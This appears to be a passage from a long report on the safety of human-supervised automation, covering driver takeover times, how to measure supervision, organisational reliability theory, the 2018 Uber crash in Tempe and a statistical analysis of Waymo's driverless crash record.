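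If a car allows only the average time for drivers to take over, many will have too little time, because a minority take much longer than the rest. Suppose that takeover times have an average of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. If the car allows exactly 2.72 seconds, about 40% of drivers will respond too late. If it allows five seconds, about one in 13 will, and if it allows ten, about one in 370. If it allows still more time, drivers may treat the very early request as a false alarm.

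Some cars allow far less time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests of two cars that alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before the car left its lane. Even a driver who responds in time may not drive well at first. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an earlier experiment in which people who took over from automatic steering swerved further and came closer to hitting an obstacle than those who had been steering all along.

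A supervisor can also lose the skill that the backup role depends on. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who used AI to find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. A change in the mix of patients could account for some of this drop, and nobody knows whether the drop lasts. If the effect is real, a hospital whose AI breaks down would have doctors who are worse at finding adenomas than they were before it bought the system.

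### What to measure

A test of a joint human-AI system needs to record more than whether the final answer was right.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Machine errors that the person corrects, divided by all machine errors | Gives the missing factor in the joint miss rate |
| False override rate | Correct outputs that the person makes wrong, divided by all correct outputs | Shows how much harm the supervision does |
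| Response time | Time from an error or alert to effective action, including the slowest cases | Shows how often help would come too late |
| Workload | Cases, alerts and minutes of checking per person per shift | Shows whether the catch rate is likely to hold on a busy day |
| Results with seeded errors | Catch rate on mistakes that testers insert deliberately | Covers errors too rare to wait for |

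Many organisations record only how often staff override the machine, but a low rate could mean either that the machine is excellent or that nobody is checking it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin therefore recommend also tracking how often people agree with wrong advice and how long they spend verifying outputs. Interpreting the rate of agreement with wrong advice requires a comparison group, because a doctor might have made the same mistake without help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a suitable design, in which doctors interview simulated patients with or without AI. The researchers count how many doctors submit a diagnosis that matches a wrong suggestion on the screen.

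The test should include workload because automation often changes the work without reducing it. Manfredi, Annicchiarico and Gravante (2026), in *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, point out that automation can make searching easier for a doctor but add the work of supervising and coordinating the system. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that staff accept fewer alerts as the number of alerts grows. A catch rate measured on a quiet afternoon with 20 cases may not apply to a night shift with 200.

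Testing a human supervisor requires seeded errors because a good machine makes too few of its own. By the rule of three, a supervisor must catch all of about 30 machine errors to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten. A machine that is wrong 2% of the time makes 30 errors in 1,500 cases, but one that is wrong once in 10,000 cases would take 300,000 cases to make as many. In medicine, testers can insert 30 errors much sooner, as long as they withdraw each one before it reaches a patient. For cars, they would have to use a simulator or a closed track.

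Seeding errors too often may keep supervisors unusually alert. A supervisor who catches 90% of errors when one output in 20 is wrong may catch far fewer when only one in 10,000 is. Testers can reduce this effect by spreading the seeded errors over months of normal work. They should also copy mistakes the machine makes, because obvious errors test only whether the supervisor is paying attention.

### Passing on the uncertain cases

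Another way to use people is selective handover, in which the machine decides the cases where its confidence score is high and passes the rest to a person. The person then has fewer cases to check and does not have to wait long for something to happen.

Suppose the machine with 200 errors in 10,000 cases refers the 1,000 cases where its confidence is lowest to a specialist, and these contain 150 of its errors. The specialist decides them afresh and gets 5% wrong, which is 50 errors. The cases the machine kept contain another 50, so the total is 100, half of what the machine would make alone. But if the machine's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the referred cases will contain only about 20 of its errors. About 180 then remain in the cases it kept, and the specialist's 50 bring the total to about 230, which is worse than using no specialist.

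Selective handover therefore protects only against mistakes that the machine makes with low confidence. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, ran the output of five language models through automatic safety checks. When the checks could withhold an output and refer the user to a clinician, at most 6% of outputs broke a safety rule and still reached the user. Without that option, the figure was as high as 50% for the weakest model. To make that model safer, the checks withheld more than half of its outputs.

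The researchers then tested a larger model and reduced the rate of rule-breaking to zero. An emergency doctor reviewed 30 outputs that had passed the checks and judged five of them potentially harmful, two of them catastrophically. All five contained errors of medical reasoning, such as a misread laboratory result, which the rules did not cover. One doctor's review of 30 outputs is a small sample, but it is enough to show that passing the checks did not make an output safe. The study also did not test how well clinicians would handle the withheld cases, and their mistakes would add to the total.

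The person can introduce the error. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings about a Waymo car in Austin that stopped correctly for a school bus. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. A safer design might have required a second opinion before the car could move, or kept it waiting until the bus left.

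Selective handover can also fail when many machines need help at once, as in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. A company that staffs its control room for the average number of requests will be short of people on the days when conditions are most unusual. Workers who see only difficult cases also get little practice on ordinary ones, so they may gradually lose their sense of what is normal.

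### When removing the person could help

The formula implies that an organisation should consider removing a supervisor who causes more harm through false overrides than he prevents by catching errors. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with the language model GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors must have rejected or failed to obtain much of the information the model could have provided. But the trial used only six cases, and their writers had already collected the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's job with a real patient.

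A machine that is more accurate than people on average may still do better when combined with a person. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, an AI system recognised a dangerous lung condition on chest X-rays with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for doctors. If the AI and the doctors make mistakes on different X-rays, dividing the cases well between them could give more accurate results than either alone. The relevant comparison is therefore between the machine alone and the best practical combination of the two, on the same cases.

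Whether to keep a human supervisor also depends on how bad each error is. Suppose a machine is wrong once in 1,000 uses, and its supervisor catches 40% of the errors but wrongly overrides 1% of correct outputs. He causes about 25 errors for each one he prevents. If the machine reads routine forms, it should run without him. If it is a surgical robot, a needless stop may delay the operation by a few minutes, while a missed error may kill the patient, so the supervisor is well worth keeping, provided he can act in time.

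Without a person, the machine must meet the safety target alone, including when it fails. A Level 2 car does not become safer when its driver falls asleep, even if he supervised it poorly while awake. A Level 4 car can drive without a person only because its designers gave it another way to handle problems, such as pulling over.

Some of the most useful supervision involves auditing a system's pooled results rather than approving each output. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians who saw one alert at a time could not have known this. A hospital that relieves its doctors of checking every output could have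 a few of them audit the pooled results and give them the authority to switch the program off.

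## Organisations as part of the system

An organisation sets the rules, schedules and targets for the doctor or safety driver who supervises a machine. It also decides how many people watch each machine, who reads the incident reports, and which safeguards to switch off when they get in the way. One bad decision can weaken several layers of protection at once. Since the 1980s, social scientists have debated whether any organisation can run complicated and dangerous technology without an eventual catastrophe.

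### Normal accidents

Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) explain in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that he thought accidents were inevitable in systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that the parts depend on each other so closely that trouble in one spreads fast. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, because everyone can see why it has stopped. According to PSNet's summary of Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*, many health care organisations meet his definition of complexity, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

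Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (CNAS, 2016) describes the accident at Three Mile Island. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. The reactor overheated and shut itself down. A pressure valve then opened as designed but stuck open, and its indicator light failed. Most of this happened within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one.

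Perrow thought that no way of organising the staff could solve this problem. Tight coupling requires central control because there is no time for discussion, but complexity requires decisions by the people on the spot, who understand the equipment. He believed an organisation cannot do both, and concluded that nobody should build such a system if an accident would be extremely serious.

Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic. They accept that backups make a system more complex and can cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of metal added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling. In the earlier example of a corrupted map spreading through a fleet of taxis, the company could hold each new map for a day and check it before the other cars use it.

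"Inevitable" also means little without a timescale. A plant with a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe each year will almost certainly have one eventually, but it has a 97% chance of getting through 30 years without one. Scharre makes the more troubling point that engineers often cannot predict the accident rate of a complex system, because they do not know all the ways its parts can interact.

### High-reliability organisations

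In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's argument. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, soon joined them. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they chose the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Weick and two colleagues later summarised the findings as five attributes. The practices in the table come mainly from Dietterich's 2018 essay. The taxi company is invented.

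| Attribute | Practice in high-reliability organisations | Equivalent at a driverless taxi company |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Staff study near misses, and treat a long quiet spell as a sign that they are not looking hard enough | Engineers investigate every emergency stop, even if the car hit nothing |
| Reluctance to simplify | Managers rotate jobs and hold adversarial reviews, to get several explanations of an odd event | A second team tries to disprove the explanation that a sensor was dirty |
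| Sensitivity to operations | A small group always follows the whole operation and checks whether known causes explain its behaviour | A control room notices that cars are braking more often in one district |
| Commitment to resilience | Teams rehearse surprises and practise improvising | Staff rehearse a power cut that strands 200 cars |
| Deference to expertise | In a crisis, decisions pass to whoever knows most, and anyone can halt operations | A junior remote worker can stop the fleet |

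Deference to expertise is the answer to Perrow's dilemma. Roberts describes organisations that are hierarchical on ordinary days but let authority pass to those with the relevant expertise in an emergency, whatever their rank. Continuous training makes this workable because it teaches people to recognise hazards and gives them grounds to trust each other's judgement.

### Applying the idea to AI

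One of three lessons Dietterich draws from this research is his rule against deploying AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable. Another is that the machine should itself contribute to the five attributes, for example by watching for near misses and knowing which member of staff to consult about a problem. He grades the available methods in *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, giving autonomous systems an A for keeping track of their situation, a B for detecting anomalies, a D for explaining them and an F for improvising solutions. He gave these grades before today's AI agents existed, and the F is now too harsh. Teams of people and AI get only a C for keeping track of their situation because of poor displays and poor communication, which better software does not automatically correct.

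His remaining lesson is that AI should monitor the people for overconfidence and inattention, and have the power to halt operations. Such a monitor would need an extremely low false alarm rate. At a company with 300 shifts a day, one that wrongly detected complacency in one shift in 100 would halt operations about three times a day, and managers would soon switch it off.

Scharre's main example comes from the US Navy, whose cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, an automated defence system that tracks aircraft and can fire at them. Dietterich writes that the crew and the system mistook the airliner for an attacker despite the identifying signal from its transponder. According to Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, which Dietterich cites, the Navy then adopted the practices of high-reliability organisations on its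 Aegis cruisers. In 1990 it also began a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, to improve how crews judge unclear threats under time pressure. Scharre concludes that only a high-reliability organisation can use autonomous weapons safely.

The reforms were sensible, but it is hard to tell how well they worked. They are tested only when a crew under threat has to identify an ambiguous aircraft, so years of uneventful patrols provide little evidence. If crews had faced ten such decisions since 1988 and got them all right, the upper 95% confidence bound on their error rate would still be about 26%.

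In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) raises another objection, that both theories start too late, once the armed forces already have the equipment, while designers and contractors make most of the decisions that affect safety years earlier. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. The battery's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long. Better habits among the crew would not have corrected the software. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program is in a similar position and needs a quick way to reach the people who can change the software.

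### The death in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found faults in the software, the supervision and the company.

The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the label changed it discarded her earlier positions, so it never determined that she was crossing. The software also did not allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them. When the car detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to avoid needless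 hard stops and to let the driver take over. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision, not if it could only make one less severe.

The driver was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing causes, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced.

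Uber had removed several safeguards. It had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the car's radar might interfere with Uber's own. About five months before the crash, it had also cut each car's crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

Some invented numbers illustrate the combined effect of such decisions. Suppose the software mishandles one jaywalker in 100, the Volvo's brakes fail to prevent one collision in ten, an attentive driver misses one in ten, and a second person misses half of what the driver misses. If these failures are independent, the car hits one jaywalker in 20,000. Without the Volvo's brakes and the second person, it hits one in 1,000. If the driver also looks away for a third of the time and misses every jaywalker during that time, the rate is at least one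 in 300, nearly 70 times the original. The software performs equally well in all three cases. The company's management is a common cause of these failures because it can weaken every layer of protection within a few months.

Uber also had warnings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its checks of the recordings caught 18 drivers breaking its rule against phone use. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. A company preoccupied with failure would have asked whether the job itself made drivers stop paying attention. Uber could not tell how common the problem was, because it kept records only of the checks that found a violation.

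Uber resumed testing nine months later with two people in each car, a maximum speed of 25 mph, and cameras that alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away. It also switched the Volvo's braking back on after changing the frequency of its own radars to stop the interference, so it had not needed to choose between the two systems. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the crash, but any developer should be able to pass a test based on an accident it has already studied.

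### Weaknesses in the theory

The Tempe case fits the theory well, but investigators only look this closely at companies that have had an accident. Other companies may have had equally careless management and better luck. Research on high-reliability organisations has the opposite bias. Roberts acknowledges that most of it starts by choosing organisations the researchers already consider reliable. If 100 chemical plants each had a 5% chance of a serious accident every year, about 60 would still have a clean record after ten years by luck. A researcher who visited only those 60 could find many admirable practices without learning whether the other 40 had them too.

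Researchers also disagree about which organisations count as highly reliable. Dulac and colleagues criticise an early definition by Roberts, under which an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. A taxi company could pass that test after 20,000 rides without a death. At the average American death rate, human drivers complete about 18 million five-mile rides per death, so passing would be almost no evidence of high reliability.

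Their more serious objection is that the original organisations were not tightly coupled or interactively complex in Perrow's sense. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct mistakes. Staff at the organisations also knew almost everything about how their technology worked. If this is right, the research shows that careful people can run well-understood systems safely, which Perrow could accept. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so a company with all five attributes might still be surprised by its own software. The attributes would help it notice and contain the problem, provided the first failure is not itself a catastrophe.

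The researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay flights in bad weather with few consequences. Dulac and colleagues cite the Vincennes as evidence that combat makes such standards harder to keep. Commercial and political pressure can have a similar effect. Before the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, NASA gave shuttle staff screensavers that counted down to a construction deadline for the space station, while its managers insisted that safety came first. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green expect states to accept riskier automation if they fear losing their ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Pressure to use a weapon of doubtful reliability may therefore also make armed forces less able to operate it carefully.

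Standards can also slip without any crisis. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, describe practical drift, in which staff gradually depart from written procedures because shortcuts save time and nothing goes wrong. When an emergency requires everyone to act together, staff no longer work the way the procedures assume. This partly reconciles the two theories, since an organisation may be highly reliable for years and then have the kind of accident that Perrow described.

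### What an assessor could check

An assessor cannot measure a safety culture as directly as a braking distance. Researchers have developed a questionnaire that scores safety habits in hospital nursing units, but no known formula converts such scores into a failure rate. Specific practices are easier to check. An assessor who visited Uber before the crash could have found most of the problems in its records.

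| What to check | Good evidence | Uber before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for safety | An experienced safety manager, independent of the developers, who can delay a test | No safety department; the head of operations also acted as safety manager, without experience in the field |
| Oversight of supervisors | Random checks, with a record of every check | Infrequent checks, usually after someone reported a problem |
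| Removal of safeguards | A written risk assessment and an equally good replacement | Built-in braking disabled without a full replacement; second crew member removed |
| Written rules | Records showing that staff follow them | Drug tests required but carried out sporadically |
| Power to stop | Past stoppages, and no punishment for those who asked for them | A formal way to request a suspension of testing introduced only after the crash |

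Arizona did not ask for any of this. The NTSB recommended that the state require each developer to submit a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers, and that the state have experts evaluate the plan before granting a permit. Developers could choose whether to send the federal regulator, NHTSA, a safety self-assessment. Only 16 had done so by late 2019, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. NHTSA did not publish any evaluation of the assessments.

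Failing an audit is much stronger evidence about how well a developer is run than passing one. If half of all developers are well run, and an audit passes 90% of those and 30% of the rest, a pass raises the probability that a developer is well run from 50% to 75%, and a fail lowers it to about 13%. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI companies. Even a well-run company may have unsafe software, so passing an audit can add to an assessor's confidence before a road test but cannot replace the test.

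Assessors can make the audit harder to pass by preparation alone. They could submit a realistic near-miss report without warning and time how long it takes to reach someone who can act on it, or interview night-shift staff and compare their answers with the written procedures. They should examine the particular unit that will run the system, because Roberts warns that the units in the original studies did not necessarily represent their parent organisations. For example, the company that owned Diablo Canyon also owned the gas pipeline that exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010.

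An audit also depends on honest records, and assessors cannot assume they will get them. When California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, it accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Audit results also go out of date, because a company can remove safeguards faster than it builds them. Uber removed the second crew member in about two months, but expected its full safety management system to take four or five years to put in place. An assessor should require notice of any cut in staff or safeguards, and repeat the relevant checks before the company makes the cut.

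## Driverless cars

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis without drivers in several American cities. Its road record is now long enough to test some claims that nobody could settle before. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that they had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. This implies about three such crashes instead of 58.

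| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle crash with an injury | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages, and the categories overlap.

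The gap is much too large to be luck, even with only three serious crashes. Allowing for chance, Waymo's true rate of serious crashes is probably between 1% and 15% of the human benchmark. Waymo reported similar results in earlier releases, with 92% fewer serious crashes over 170 million miles (Waymo, 2026) and 94% fewer over 220 million miles to the end of March 2026 (Waymo's June announcement, 2026). The count of serious crashes stayed at three between March and June, but it may still rise, because Waymo takes severity from police reports and records it as unknown if it cannot get the report in time.

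### How the human benchmark works

Waymo estimates how often human drivers crash from police crash records and official traffic figures for the areas where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It counts the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles driven. A robotaxi that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has the same rate per vehicle, but would look twice as bad if researchers compared it with the human rate of one crash in 200 miles.

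Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, whereas a robotaxi company must report all of its own. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious crashes or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

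Adjusting for location matters more. Suppose a city centre has six injury crashes per million miles and the suburbs have two. If people do a fifth of their driving in the centre, their average is 2.8. A robotaxi that does four-fifths of its driving there should be compared with 5.2, the human rate for that mix of driving. If the robotaxi has 2.8 crashes per million miles, it looks no better than a person against the overall human average, but 46% better against the adjusted rate.

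Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Its own cars' rates are close, at 0.67 and 0.56. The larger percentage reduction in San Francisco (90%, against 71% in Phoenix) therefore comes mostly from the higher human crash rate on the streets its cars use there.

Waymo cannot adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, though old cars seem to explain little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving the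 latest generation of cars. The injury figures are based on only two claims against Waymo.

### Why other studies give different figures

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano et al., 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), the largest reduction it found was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. The pattern still held in the figures to June 2026, when Waymo had 15 junction collisions with injuries and human drivers would have had about 404. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169.

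The main independent check comes from IIHS, a road safety institute funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside entering a parking lot, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They kept 64 driverless Waymo crashes, including doubtful cases.

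| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result is very weak evidence because it is based on only two crashes. Waymo's true crash rate there could be anywhere from one-eighth to nearly four times the human rate.

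The 68% reduction is smaller than Waymo's 95% mainly because it includes minor crashes, many of which other drivers cause by running into a robotaxi. For crashes with injuries, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. This agreement is reassuring because the two groups handled unreported crashes differently.

The IIHS and Waymo estimates differ more for San Francisco. The IIHS researchers compared Waymo with human drivers across the whole urban area, without adjusting for where in the area its cars drive. They put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap, and its adjustment for location probably explains most of the rest. Waymo's injury reduction in the city is about 76% on the IIHS benchmark and 90% on its own.

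Adjusting for location is fairer in principle, because a taxi in a crowded centre faces more hazards than a commuter in a suburb. But the result then depends heavily on a statistical model chosen by the company that benefits. It would be useful for an independent group to repeat the adjustment, which is possible because Waymo publishes the data behind it.

Waymo's injury figures are also lower partly because its cars are often empty. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 IIHS crashes, and 25 of those 31 damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with someone inside. If crashes with empty cars had hurt people as often as the others, the 81% reduction would be about 74%. Across all American driverless operators, a smaller share of crashes injure someone than among human drivers, and Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of that difference. The injuries avoided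 this way still count as a benefit, although empty taxis also add traffic. Airbags in a Waymo deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injuries, so empty seats cannot account for most of the benefit.

Another weakness is that companies write the crash reports. Jang had a language model read them to decide which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car hit the other vehicle, but the model concluded this from the company's account in only seven. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but the IIHS researchers depended on the same accounts to decide which crashes to count.

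### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles to expect a statistically significant result. The IIHS data allow a rough one. Human drivers in the four areas had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. (The national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles would give only three. But a fatal crash between two cars appears in both drivers' records, so involvements are the right comparison for one company's fleet.)

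Waymo's cars were involved in at least two fatal crashes. The first was in San Francisco on January 19, 2025, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. An empty Waymo had stopped at a red light with another car behind it when a speeding SUV ran into them, causing a six-car pile-up that killed one person. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* describes the second, in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another car then hit the motorcycle. Waymo's city figures imply that two of its three serious crashes were in the San Francisco area and one was around Phoenix, which includes Tempe. These two fatal crashes are probably among the three. If so, at most one other fatal crash by June 2026 meets Waymo's criteria, unless a police report is missing.

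These figures do not include a later death in Dallas. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car hit a man on August 7, 2026, and that he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane.

Waymo's record makes it likely, but doesn't quite prove, that its cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. They have been in two fatal crashes, compared with six expected at the human rate. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. If Waymo had had three crashes, the equivalent figure would be 15%. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's true rate runs from 4% to 120% of the human rate.

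Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumed no deaths. With two fatal crashes, Waymo needs about 286 million miles to show that its fatal crash rate is no higher than the local human rate. With three, it needs about 352 million. Waymo was adding about 17 million miles a month in the spring of 2026, so it should have passed 286 million in July. To show that its rate is less than half the human one, it would need about 570 million miles with no fatal crash beyond the first two.

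Neither crash seems to have been Waymo's fault. If we exclude them, a fair comparison must also exclude human drivers who weren't at fault, such as those hit by someone else at a red light. Suppose human drivers were at fault in half of the six crashes we would expect them to be involved in. A fleet as careless as people would then have no at-fault crashes about 5% of the time, so this comparison also falls just short of firm proof.

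Waymo's serious crashes may be more likely to be fatal than those of human drivers, so 95% fewer serious crashes may not mean 95% fewer deaths. Roughly one in ten serious crashes among human drivers is fatal, while for Waymo it was apparently two out of three. Waymo's numbers are tiny, but the difference is plausible because its cars avoid most of the crashes they could cause themselves, so a larger share of the rest involve somebody else doing something extreme.

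Waymo has also tested its software in simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software lacks the faults that lead people to cause fatal crashes, such as speeding and drunkenness. But all of these crashes began with a human mistake, so the simulations could not reveal mistakes that only the software would make.

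### Mistakes that crash rates miss

Waymo's mistakes seem to differ from human ones. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 in which someone reported an injury or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, and in another 24, someone ran into one from a different direction. It found only one crash in which a moving Waymo hit someone and might have been partly to blame. The car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 mph.

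The IIHS data give little evidence that the many rear-end collisions happen because Waymo's cars brake too suddenly. Per mile, other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often than they ran into the back of a human-driven car, though chance could explain that difference. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

A more serious problem is where the cars stop. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge in the rain, though the car was not qualified for freeways. It stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp. About two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

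That crash does not count against Waymo in its comparison, because nothing touched its car. Police data leave out vehicles that were not hit, so Waymo leaves them out of its own data too. This is fair if robotaxis and human drivers cause such crashes equally often, but it understates the harm robotaxis do if they are more likely to stop in dangerous places.

Other harms involve no crash. In March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to the news report *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), which adds that such delays rarely appear in federal data. The same month, a passenger in Miami described a Waymo that reached the edge of its permitted area and blocked a freeway ramp for 45 minutes. When a crash does appear in the data, the worst part may still be missing. A Waymo in Scottsdale ran over the foot of a teenager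 who had got out while it was moving, then stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes. The data include an injury but not how long the car stayed on the foot.

It is hard to say how much such cases should change the overall judgement, because human drivers also block ambulances and nobody counts how often. A city could find out by having its fire and ambulance crews log every delay and the kind of vehicle responsible.

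### How far the record extends

Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas with almost no snow. Quartz reports analysts' concerns that the cars drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance, and that most of the data come from Waymo or its partners. The results do not cover freeways. Between April 11 and May 18, 2026, 13 Waymo cars reportedly drove into closed or active freeway construction zones, according to the AI Incident Database's *Waymo Driver* page, and the company restricted its freeway service.

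A good record in one city also does not guarantee the same result in the next. Jang treats this as an insurer's pricing problem. In the model, an insurer setting a rate for one of four cities that Waymo already serves should base only 12% to 46% of its estimate on that city's own record and the rest on pooled experience elsewhere. A new city has no record, so the estimate for it depends entirely on how closely it resembles the others. The same applies to new software, and Waymo's totals combine every version it has used.

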